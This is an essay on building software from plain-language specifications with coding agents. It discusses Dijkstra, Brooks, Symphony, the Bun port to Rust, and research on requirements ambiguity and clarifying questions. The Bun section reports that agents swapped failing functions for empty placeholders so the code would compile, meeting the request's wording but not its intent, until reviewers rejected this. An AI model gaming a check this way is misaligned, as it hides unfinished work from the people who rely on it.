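Some developers publish a specification instead of code. Drew Breunig's *All You Need is Specs?* introduces whenwords, a library that turns timestamps into phrases like "3 hours ago". It contains no code, only a specification of about 500 lines, 125 tests and a prompt to paste into a coding agent. Breunig reports that Anthropic's Claude produced a working version on the first attempt in every language he tried, including Ruby, Rust and Bash. The prompt tells the agent to keep running the tests until they all pass, so a machine can check the generated code against part of the source.

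Breunig calls the project silly and gives several reasons people will still want libraries with code. If somebody adds a line to the specification to fix the Elixir version, the maintainer can't easily tell whether the change broke the Ruby version. Bugs are also hard to reproduce when every user has a different program.

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, makes a stronger claim from an even shorter text. He had a model write a 926-word specification of a coding agent, and Claude Code implemented it as a single Python file. The new agent was then given the same specification and wrote another working agent. Monperrus checked both programs by hand and concluded that engineers should review the specification and treat the code as disposable. To find ambiguities, he suggests giving the specification to two independent implementers and comparing how their programs behave. Differences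 would reveal a gap in the text, though two models could also agree because they had made the same guess. Monperrus leaves open whether the method would work for a specification of 100,000 words.

OpenAI's Symphony is a larger example. It assigns a coding agent to each open job on a team's task board, and people review the results. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) presents Symphony as a written specification. The document is 2,169 lines long, according to Lossless Group, which keeps notes on open specifications. OpenAI also supplies a version written in Elixir, but labels it a prototype and recommends that users build their own. OpenAI says some of its teams merged 500% more code changes with Symphony, though that figure measures the benefit of using the program, not of generating it from a document.

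### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra rejected the idea of generating programs from plain language decades before anyone could try it. His short essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (EWD667), from the late 1970s, starts from the common complaint that computers carry out instructions even when they contain an obvious mistake. Some people blamed formal notation for this and wanted to instruct machines in their native language. They expected to do less work themselves because the machine would do more.

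Dijkstra replies that changing the interface between a person and a machine can create more work for both, because communicating across the interface is also work. Someone who gives instructions in English saves the effort of writing code, but may spend even longer explaining what they meant and checking how the machine interpreted it.

His evidence comes from the history of mathematics. In his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and progress resumed only when Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole developed symbols. Those symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. This history is very compressed, but a quadratic equation is indeed much harder to solve in sentences than in symbols.

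Dijkstra argues that symbols help because a step in a formal text only has to follow a few simple rules. People can check the step against those rules, which exposes nonsense that ordinary language lets through. He thinks the "naturalness" of our native languages amounts to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". In the square-root example, starting the upper bound at n was a mistake that sounded sensible in English, but the developer could not discharge the proof obligation that came with it.

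The essay ends with Dijkstra's suspicion that machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in *On the success of 'natural language programming'* that we have now built them. It is less clear whether they reduce people's work. The developers whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that agents behaved more reliably with written specifications, but that planning and reviewing took more effort. These are the impressions of 21 people, eight of whom make such tools, and the study did not measure effort.

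### What is left when code is cheap?

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties lie in the concepts themselves, meaning the data, the rules and how they interact. Accidental ones come from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, removing all of it speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. If half of the work is accidental, instant and flawless coding would only double a team's speed.

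Brooks believed that most of the remaining difficulty was essential, and that the hardest part was deciding precisely what to build. He wrote that clients usually do not know what they want and cannot specify it completely until they have tried some versions.

Brooks was sceptical about "automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem, which people had been predicting for almost 40 years. He cited the computer scientist David Parnas, who said the phrase "always has been a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Parnas held that in most cases people have to specify the method of solution, not the problem. Brooks allowed a few exceptions, such as sorting, where a handful of parameters describe the problem and known rules select among standard methods. He found it hard to imagine how this approach could extend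 to ordinary software.

Language models have greatly widened the range of programs that can be generated from a description of what is wanted. A developer can now ask for a timestamp library without saying how to write one, just as a developer in 1986 could ask for a sorting program. Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental work has held up better than his forecast. Someone still has to decide whether the library should report 90 minutes ago as one hour or two. A model can make that choice, so essential work is not always human work, but the choice is right only if the library's users can accept it.

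### Is the Symphony document really code?

Gabriella Gonzalez makes a charge against Symphony that is much like Parnas's. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all, she argues that a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably must become code or something very like it.

Gonzalez's excerpts from the Symphony document include a list of 14 data fields for each agent session, most of them with types. There is also a formula for the delay in milliseconds before Symphony retries a failed job:

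delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

With the default maximum of five minutes, Symphony waits 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then five minutes each time after that. Another part of the document gives the start-up procedure line by line in pseudocode, an informal notation for algorithms. The document is about a sixth as long as the Elixir program.

Some of these passages support the charge better than others. The retry formula is exact, but so is the rule that the zoo's barrier must unlock within 250 milliseconds, which belongs in a specification because it describes behaviour at the boundary with the world. The start-up pseudocode is closer to code because it sets out how to produce the behaviour. Hillel Wayne's reply, *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, describes a specification as corresponding to a set of acceptable programs, and code as one program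 in that set. Adding detail makes the set smaller, but the specification remains distinct from code as long as more than one program fits it.

Gonzalez also asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the document in Haskell. She had to prompt Claude to fix several bugs, and even after the error messages stopped, the program made no progress on the sample job of creating an empty repository. This was one trial with one agent in March 2026, in a less widely used language, and newer models might do better. Gonzalez responds to the point about Haskell that an agent which struggles with it cannot generalise reliably beyond its training data. That may be true, but it would be a weakness of the agent and would not show that the document lacked detail.

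IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, implement Symphony in Elixir and then in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python to expose ambiguities in the specification. OpenAI had extracted that specification from a system it was already running, so its engineers, unlike people starting a new project, knew from experience what they wanted before they wrote it down.

A precise document would not guarantee a correct program either. Gonzalez gives the example of YAML, a widely used data format with an extremely detailed specification and an official set of tests. Most YAML software still does not fully conform to the specification. Much of that software predates coding agents, so human programmers have the same trouble.

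Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners agreed specifications should capture intent, yet many put implementation details in theirs. These details may help an agent, but they go out of date as the code changes.

### When is a short text enough?

The Symphony document is a sixth of the length of the program and still leaves a great deal for the model to supply. Monperrus's 926 words leave even more. Short texts can work because the reader and writer share conventions. A model that has seen many coding agents can fill in most of what Monperrus left out.

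Wayne gives the example of a customer who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres. The request does not specify the programming language, whether the tool should be a website or a phone app, or whether to treat a mile as 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. If the customer would be happy with any reasonable version, the request is sufficient even though it is incomplete.

In *On Natural Language Programming* (2025), Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub Next, argues that well-written natural language is now good enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that matter to people. He proposes replacing symbolic precision with clarity as the standard. In *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), he compares the practice to constraint programming, in which a programmer states some conditions and the computer finds a solution that meets them. He argues that what critics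 call ambiguity is often useful generality, and that the skill often lies in specifying less.

This works when the writer is indifferent to what the text leaves out. But the text looks the same when the writer has forgotten something. If the zoo's manager does not mention unused credit, she may not care how the program handles it, or she may never have thought of it.

In *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, Vivek Haldar accepts what Dijkstra says about formal notation for software that needs rigour, such as operating systems and compilers. But he argues that a social network or a typical business application has no clear standard of correctness at the outset. Product managers specify such software in natural language, then work with engineers and designers until everyone finds the result acceptable. This is close to Brooks's view of clients, and it makes fast, cheap prototypes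 very useful.

Brooker adds that almost all programs have started from natural language. Teams cope with its ambiguity through context and conversation, for example by asking whether a "daily average" means the mean or the median. He regards repeated corrections as the normal way to arrive at a specification. That is a good defence of working with agents in English but a weaker one of spec-as-source, because if part of the meaning comes from the conversation, an agent that receives only the document may build something different.

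Brooker also wants developers to go back to formal languages when exact answers matter, especially when a wrong answer might not look wrong. His example is Paxos, a method that lets several computers agree on a value even if some fail. He traces a common bug in Paxos software to an ambiguity in a published English description of the method.

Recent benchmarks suggest that agents working from prose often produce programs that are almost, but not entirely, correct. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), agents receive a requirements document, a description of the program's interface and an empty folder, and they succeed only if the finished program passes every hidden test. Of 121 fully judged failures, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for game development. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed about 93% of one level's checks on average, but met every requirement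 in only 26 of 47 tasks. Such a program could be a very good first draft for the applications Haldar has in mind, but a single wrong rule can make an implementation of Paxos unsafe.

### The port of Bun

In 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that they translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. That scale seems to settle the question in favour of plain language. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

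Sumner directed the work largely in English. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide based on the discussion. About 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel, with two reviewers checking each piece of code for faults. Sumner merged the new version when the whole test suite passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted.

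Those English instructions told the agents how to translate the code. They did not need to describe what Bun should do, because the agents had the old program and its tests. Sumner wanted as few changes in behaviour as possible, so the requirement was essentially "do what the Zig version does". The test suite made over a million checks in a single run, and because it was written in TypeScript, it worked on the Rust version too.

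One of the 19 known regressions shows how much this helped. When Bun read a certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last byte and the Rust version crashed. The team fixed the bug by making the Rust version ignore the byte too. If Bun had been new, the team would have had no earlier behaviour to copy, and somebody would have had to decide what should happen.

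Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. Zig always runs the code inside an assert, which checks that a condition holds, but Rust omits everything inside a debug_assert! from release builds. One of these checks contained a step that Bun needed, so a feature for updating web pages during development worked in test builds but sometimes failed in released ones. The mistake was not obvious in the formal notation, but Sumner could explain it precisely because both languages have exact rules.

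The English instructions also caused trouble. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which satisfied the wording of the request but not its intent. Sumner spotted the problem and had the reviewers reject such workarounds.

Translating a program is hard even with the old code available. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on translating existing programs, the best agent from an older generation passed only 48.2% of the tests. Bun's success therefore reflects better models as well as Sumner's careful organisation of the work.

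An agent building new software like Bun from a plain-language specification would have to write its own tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gives agents plain-language specifications of 165 open-source applications and asks them to write a full set of tests for each. It then runs the tests on versions of the applications with deliberate faults. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents stayed below 40%. These results suggest that an agent's own tests would miss many mistakes.

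The port shows that agents can carry a very large body of precise decisions from one programming language to another, but not that they could have worked out those decisions from a description in English. Sumner wrote the first line of Bun in April 2021, so its developers had spent five years deciding what it should do before the agents began.

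## What does a language model do with a requirement that has several meanings?

A language model usually picks one meaning and writes a program for it, without mentioning the others. The agents that ported Bun could settle any question by checking the old program. New software has no such reference, so the choice depends on the wording of the request and what the model can infer from context. Human engineers face the same problem, and researchers in requirements engineering had studied it for decades before models wrote code.

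### How engineers dealt with ambiguity

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) sorts ambiguity into four broad classes by its cause. The examples below come from that handbook and from *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001).

| Class | Cause | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
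| Lexical | A word has several meanings | "The alarm is turned off" | The noise stops, or the alarm can no longer sound |
| Syntactic | The sentence has several grammatical structures | "Show the weather for the next 24 hours" | Show a 24-hour forecast, or show the current weather for 24 hours |
| Semantic | The logic of the sentence has several forms | "All sections have a hallway" | They share one hallway, or each has its own |
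| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on context | "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze" | The roads freeze, or the trucks do |

Readers can usually resolve purely linguistic ambiguities with common sense, for example by assuming that a requirement isn't about trucks freezing. It is much more common for an ambiguity to be visible only to someone who knows the project. Kamsties and colleagues report 54 ambiguities of this kind in one requirements document, and only four linguistic ones.

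Their main example is a rule for a water tank: shut off the pumps if the level stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The engineers took the condition to mean that the lowest level in the past four seconds was above 100 metres. But the tank had large waves. If they moved the surface between 98 and 110 metres every two seconds, the average level would be dangerously high, yet the pumps would keep running because the level kept dipping below 100. A rule based on the average level would shut them off.

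Another of their examples is the difference between indicative and optative statements. A statement that lift doors open only where the lift has stopped could describe an existing mechanical lock (indicative) or set a requirement for the software (optative). A programmer who assumes there is a lock will write no code to keep the doors shut.

The worst ambiguities are the ones nobody notices. Berry and colleagues call it "unconscious disambiguation" when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one, and they admit they saw no ambiguity in the pump rule themselves. Translating a requirement into a formal language doesn't necessarily help, because an engineer who has misread it will write a precise version of the wrong requirement.

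The traditional remedies for ambiguity are review and conversation. According to Kamsties and colleagues, the most effective check is to ask several people what a requirement means and compare their answers, but this is practical only for small sets of requirements. Berry and colleagues describe a similar test with ten readers, and note that an eleventh might still find another meaning. They also report that some researchers are happy to leave ambiguities unresolved for a while, because resolving them early can force people to make decisions before they are ready.

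### Two programs from one sentence

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested how ambiguity affects language models. They built a benchmark called Orchid, which uses a stricter definition than the handbooks do. A requirement R is ambiguous for code generation if it has two plausible readings, I and J, and there is an input x such that

F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x)

Here F_I(x) is the output that reading I requires for the input x. Two readings that require the same output for every input do not count as an ambiguity, however different they sound.

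One Orchid task is to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of whole numbers and keep the rest in order. These two Python functions both do that:

```
def reading_a(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]

def reading_b(numbers):
    result = []
    for x in numbers:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

Given the list [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], the first function returns [1, 3, 5] because it drops every number that appears more than once. The second returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] because it keeps the first copy of each number. Both functions return the same result on a list with no repeats, so a developer who tries only [1, 2, 3] will not discover that there was a choice.

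### How Orchid was built and what it found

Orchid contains 1,304 short programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. Each task has four ambiguous variants, for a total of 5,216. One variant has a lexical ambiguity, one a syntactic ambiguity and one a semantic ambiguity. The fourth is vague because it leaves out a necessary detail, so many of the vague variants are really underspecified rather than ambiguous.

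Yang and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write the variants. One copy of the model rewrote the requirement, and another judged whether the result sounded natural, had the intended kind of ambiguity and would affect the code. If the variant failed, they tried again, up to five times. A third copy then listed the possible readings. People checked and corrected 1,312 of the variants, which took more than 246 hours, but nobody checked the other 3,904 individually.

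The researchers then had six models write five programs for each original requirement and each variant. This table shows results for the tasks that people had checked. Scores are the percentage of programs that passed all the tests, and losses are in percentage points, averaged here over the four kinds of variant.

| Model | Released | HumanEval+ score, original wording | Average loss | BigCodeBench score, original wording | Average loss |
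|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 73% | 7.8 | 45% | 29.3 |
| CodeLlama | August 2023 | 34% | 4.2 | 6% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 77% | 12.7 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | September 2024 | 69% | 5.6 | 43% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 81% | 6.2 | 48% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 78% | 2.8 | 34% | 4.2 |

Across the whole benchmark, ambiguity lowered scores by an average of 7.2 points, or about 4 points if GPT-4 is excluded. On BigCodeBench, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points on every kind of variant, while no other model lost more than about 10. Because GPT-4's losses were so similar across variants, they look more like a quirk of that model or its set-up than an effect of ambiguity. All six models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models would score.

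A model can score lower without writing worse code, because the tests come from the original tasks and accept only the original meaning. One vague variant asks for the product of a number's digits, which is 180 for 3526. The original task wanted the product of only the odd digits, which is 15. A model that multiplies all the digits follows the new wording exactly but fails the test. The drop in score therefore measures how often a model departs from the original meaning, which it sometimes had no way of knowing.

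Comparing repeated attempts is more informative because it does not depend on which reading is right. Yang and colleagues counted how often each pair of a model's five programs gave different results on the tests. On the HumanEval+ tasks, this conflict rate rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 6% to 22% for Qwen-2.5-Coder. A developer who makes the same ambiguous request twice may therefore get two programs that behave differently. But bugs can also make programs give different results, which is why the rate was not zero for the original requirements.

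### Can models tell when a requirement is ambiguous?

Yang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each requirement was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 spotted at least 94% of the ambiguous variants of every kind, but its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was only about 50%. There was one original for each variant, so a model that called everything ambiguous would also have a precision of 50%, and Claude 3.5 did almost exactly that. Warnings on nearly every requirement are of little use, though some of the false alarms may have been fair, since Berry and colleagues argue that somebody can always find a second meaning in a specification.

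The models were worse at explaining the ambiguity. For syntactic ambiguities in the checked BigCodeBench tasks, 73% of Claude 3.5's answers described the requirement as ambiguous but didn't correctly identify the ambiguous words. Another 8% only identified the words, and 17% also offered plausible readings or ways to clarify them. The best result for any model and kind of ambiguity was 63%, for DeepSeek-V3 on semantic ambiguity.

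In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses when they deleted details from 419 programming problems and let six models ask about what was missing. One shortened problem gives two numbers, A and B, and requires "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The models that wrote the best code were not necessarily good at asking questions. Extra reasoning improved the models' code but hardly helped them spot ambiguities, and they did much worse when a problem had several ambiguities.

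### Using disagreement to find the right question

Monperrus suggests comparing independent implementations, which can reveal an ambiguity that a model cannot identify on its own. If a model writes ten programs for the same request and they give different results for some input, a developer can say what should happen for that input. This is like giving the requirement to ten readers, but it costs far less.

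Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, turned this idea into a system called TiCoder. It works as follows:

1. The developer describes a function, and a language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. TiCoder shows the developer the test that divides the programs most evenly.
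4. The developer answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the behaviour is undefined for that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict a "right" or "wrong" answer, then returns to step 3 until it runs out of tests or reaches a limit.
6. The developer receives the remaining programs, along with the tests she approved.

To choose a test in step 3, TiCoder counts how many programs pass and how many fail each test, then divides the smaller count by the larger. Suppose that four of ten programs follow reading A of "remove duplicates" and six follow reading B. The test "[1, 2, 2] gives [1, 2]" passes on six programs and fails on four, so its score is 4/6, or about 0.67. The test "[1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]" passes on all ten and scores 0, so TiCoder would show the developer the first test. If she says it is wrong, TiCoder discards the six programs that follow reading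 B, and she doesn't need to notice that the requirement was ambiguous.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each programmer did three tasks, each time looking for the one correct program among five suggestions or saying that there was none. In one task, they saw all five programs. In another, they first judged two tests as right or wrong, which removed one or two of the programs. In the third, they supplied the correct output for two tests.

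| | No tests | Judge the tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

People made more mistakes when they had to supply outputs than when they answered yes or no. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards the correct program. The yes-or-no version can also go wrong, since the people who wrote 3 might have accepted that answer if TiCoder had suggested it.

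The study was small, and the researchers told participants what each function should do. It therefore shows that tests help people recognise the right program when they already know what they want, but it doesn't show whether tests help them decide what they want.

TiCoder also has nothing to ask about if all the candidate programs implement the same interpretation of the requirement. In the Orchid experiment, about 72% of the pairs of programs that GPT-4 wrote for ambiguous HumanEval+ requirements gave the same results on the tests. So a requirement can be ambiguous even when the programs agree, although disagreement is still a good reason to ask a question.

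A 2026 survey of the problem, *Intent Formalization*, presents TiCoder as a lightweight first step towards a formal specification, because the approved tests remain useful after the code changes. Most later experiments, however, concern coding agents that work on whole projects and ask questions in ordinary language.

### Do agents ask before they build?

Older agents mostly don't ask what the user meant. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real reports of software problems and had a model shorten them, leaving out details such as error messages. Another model played the user and answered the agent's questions using the full report. This tests missing information more than double meanings, but the agent has the same choice between asking and guessing.

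The agents almost never asked questions unless the instructions mentioned asking. The researchers then gave them a mixture of full and shortened reports, with three levels of encouragement to ask. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked questions on 82% of the shortened reports and only 3% of the full ones. With a neutral instruction, it failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing at any level, while Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost every report when encouraged.

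When the researchers required agents to ask questions, the agents solved up to 74% more of the shortened problems than they had without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full reports.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 300 tasks with three to five gaps each. About 42% of the gaps were missing facts, 36% were ambiguities and 22% were contradictions. The agents could ask for help at any time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only about 39% when it had to decide what to ask. No agent solved more than about one in eight of the software tasks when it had to decide what to ask.

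These results make guessing look worse than it is in ordinary work, where many guesses are right. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or by a lucky guess, and kept only tasks that models almost always failed without help.

They also found that an agent often has to start work before it can know what to ask. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" seems clear until the agent looks for a definition of "quick" and finds none. When Claude Opus 4.6 could not look at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

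Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested the most recent models. They based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The instructions told the agents to ask a simulated client about anything unclear, and then to build the software with no further help. For two of the nine models, the researchers compared this with two other conditions. The figures are the percentage of tasks in which the software passed every test:

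| Model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions clearly helped, though some of the gain probably came from learning practical details the tests relied on, such as how to start the program. The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Because every agent had instructions to ask, the experiment does not show whether current models would ask on their own.

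The agents sometimes got requirements wrong even after the client had fully explained them. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents on what the client wanted, they answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of these requirements.

### When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking when

p × w > q

where p is the probability that the model would guess wrong, w is the cost of a wrong guess and q is the cost of the question. If answering takes a minute and a wrong guess would waste an hour, the model should ask whenever it has more than a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong.

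Berry and colleagues give a traditional estimate of w. A mistake in the requirements that costs one unit to fix at the start costs about 10 during coding and 200 after release. Coding agents have probably reduced the figure for coding, because they can rewrite a function in seconds once somebody notices it is wrong. They help much less with mistakes that nobody notices. If a shop asks for a program to remove duplicates from its mailing list and gets reading A, every customer who signed up twice will vanish from the list. The shop may find out only when those customers complain.

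An agent can also ask too many questions. Trinh and colleagues score agents on the share of gaps they ask about and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four out of five gaps gets 14.5% on their combined measure. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software tasks, warns that extra questions can waste the user's time without improving the result, and that the answers can fill the model's context with irrelevant information.

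Agents can spare users some questions by looking for answers themselves first. In the Ambig-SWE experiment, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked about the behaviour the user wanted. Deepseek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user would not know. As another low-effort precaution, Yang and colleagues suggest having the model restate the requirement and list its assumptions before anyone uses the code. The user then only has to correct the wrong ones, although the list will omit any assumptions the model did not identify.

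In all these experiments with agents, the simulated user had the answers from the start. A real client may not think about duplicates until somebody asks. Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues argue in *Interview Review* that noticing an ambiguity during an interview can help an analyst bring out knowledge that the customer had not put into words. A question can therefore be useful even when the model would have guessed correctly, because answering it may remind the client of something else she needs.

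## What happens to everything the specification leaves unsaid?

Whoever writes the program decides what the specification leaves open. In the refinement calculus, an implementer may choose any behaviour that the specification allows, and the program is correct whichever she picks. A language model has the same freedom wherever a request doesn't specify what to do. But people may leave something out because they don't mind what happens or because they assume everyone knows what they want.

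### The freedom to choose

Suppose a specification requires only that the square of r is 4:

r:[true, r² = 4]

The programs r := 2 and r := −2 both refine this specification, because 2² and (−2)² both equal 4. A program that tosses a coin to choose between them is also correct, and so is one that returns 2 on weekdays and −2 at weekends.

The rest of the software cannot rely on any particular choice. The weakest precondition wp(r:[true, r² = 4], r > 0) is false, because −2 satisfies the specification and is not positive. A developer who uses this fragment in a larger program must therefore prove that it works for both 2 and −2. A colleague can then replace r := 2 with r := −2 without rechecking anything else.

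Some omissions from a specification restrict the program. It may change only the variables listed in the specification's frame, so it must leave any others alone. A plain-language prompt has no frame, so a coding agent has to guess which parts of a project it may change.

Permitting a random choice is also different from requiring one. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, point out that an implementer can replace a free choice between 0 and 1 with "always 1", but cannot replace a fair coin toss that way. If someone specifies raffle software by writing "pick one of the entrants", a program that always picks the first name on the list meets the specification.

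This freedom is useful in design because it lets people postpone decisions. In the square-root derivation, the specification for mid allowed any value strictly between the bounds, so the developer could choose the midpoint for speed. Leaving choices open also keeps specifications short. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a login system whose specification lists only two outcomes for an attempt, success and failure. An automatic checker can explore both without anyone having to describe how passwords work.

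This freedom becomes a hazard when the writer did have a preference. If r is the side of a square flower bed with an area of four square metres, a specification of only r² = 4 still allows r to be −2. The writer left out r > 0 because lengths are obviously positive, but under the refinement calculus, an omission always means that any value meeting the specification is acceptable.

### How a correct program can give away a secret

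Some omissions are harder to spot than a missing sign. Imagine a cash machine that prints a four-digit reference number on each receipt. Let h be the customer's PIN, which is hidden, and v the reference number, which anyone can read. The designers don't care what the number is:

```
choose v from 0000 to 9999      (specification)
v := h                          (implementation)
```

The implementation prints the customer's PIN on the receipt, yet it is a valid refinement because the assignment law requires only a proof that the PIN, h, lies between 0000 and 9999, as every PIN does. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, calls this the Refinement Paradox and credits Jacob's work from 1988.

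The ordinary definition of refinement does not rule out the leak because it applies to each final state separately. The specification allows any reference number, so a receipt numbered 4071 satisfies the specification even when the PIN is 4071. The leak is visible only when we compare the outcomes for different PINs, and an ordinary postcondition about v and h cannot express that comparison.

Morgan solves this by adding a third variable, H, called the shadow. It contains every value that h could still have, as far as an observer can tell. Suppose the observer knows nothing at first, so H contains all 10,000 PINs. After "choose v", H still contains all 10,000, but after v := h it contains only one. Morgan's stricter definition allows a refinement step only if H ends up at least as large as the specification would have left it, so it rejects v := h. It still accepts v := 0, because the observer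 learns nothing from it.

The stricter definition has a surprising consequence. Consider a program that copies the PIN into v, wipes it, and then makes a free choice:

```
v := h; v := 0; choose v from 0000 to 9999
```

Wiping v just before choosing a new value doesn't affect the result, so a developer can delete v := 0. She can then refine the free choice to "leave v as it is". Only v := h remains, which leaks h. Both steps are routine and neither involves a secret, so Morgan wants to keep them valid. The theory must therefore treat the original program as leaking too, so it has to assume that an observer sees and remembers every value v ever had.

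Accounts differ on whether the specification or the refinement is at fault. Morgan's 2007 account treats "choose v" as secure and forbids refining it to v := h. McIver and Morgan's probabilistic account measures the most a program could reveal under any permitted choice. By that measure, "choose v" can leak about 13.3 bits, the whole PIN, so it was insecure from the start. McIver and Morgan also say there is no real paradox, because refinement preserves only certain properties. On either account, secrecy survives only if someone requires the developer to prove it.

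Language models may omit a security measure if the specification doesn't mention it. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) had 14 models write a DNS resolver, the program that looks up the internet address of a website. Attackers try to fool resolvers with forged replies. One established defence is to mix capital and small letters at random in each query and reject any reply that doesn't copy the pattern exactly. The specification did not mention this defence, and all 42 programs lacked it. After the researchers added one paragraph describing it, the attack succeeded against 13 of 38 programs, so most of the models could write the defence when told about it. The success rate of a different attack, which the specification already covered, stayed at 24%.

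### What 72 developers left out

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested how much it helps when people write down more of what they want. They recruited 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering within the past five years. Each person used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write a Python function for one of two tasks:

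- Suggest start times for a meeting, given the day's calendar and the length of the meeting. The times should respect "typical working hours".
- Decide whether a set of requests can be met with limited resources.

Both descriptions were deliberately incomplete. For example, the first did not say when the working day starts.

Onagh and Nayebi divided the participants into three groups of 24, balanced by Python skill and experience with language models. One group could start prompting at once. Another first had to complete a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last group had a fuller template, with added fields for invariants, things the program must never do, edge cases and rules for breaking ties, but no field for acceptance criteria. Everyone wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them. The researchers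 then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

| | No template | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Programs that passed every test | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Failure rate: invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failure rate: unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failure rate: omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
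| Failure rate: edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Failure rate: tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full one by 47.2%. Violations of invariants fell by 66.1% and unsupported assumptions by 59.5%. Even with the full template, the average program failed about a third of the tests.

The full template probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. A simple comparison of the three groups was strongly significant. In a model that also accounted for the task, the full template was associated with 52% fewer failures, with a plausible range of 7% to 76%. That result was no longer significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make several comparisons.

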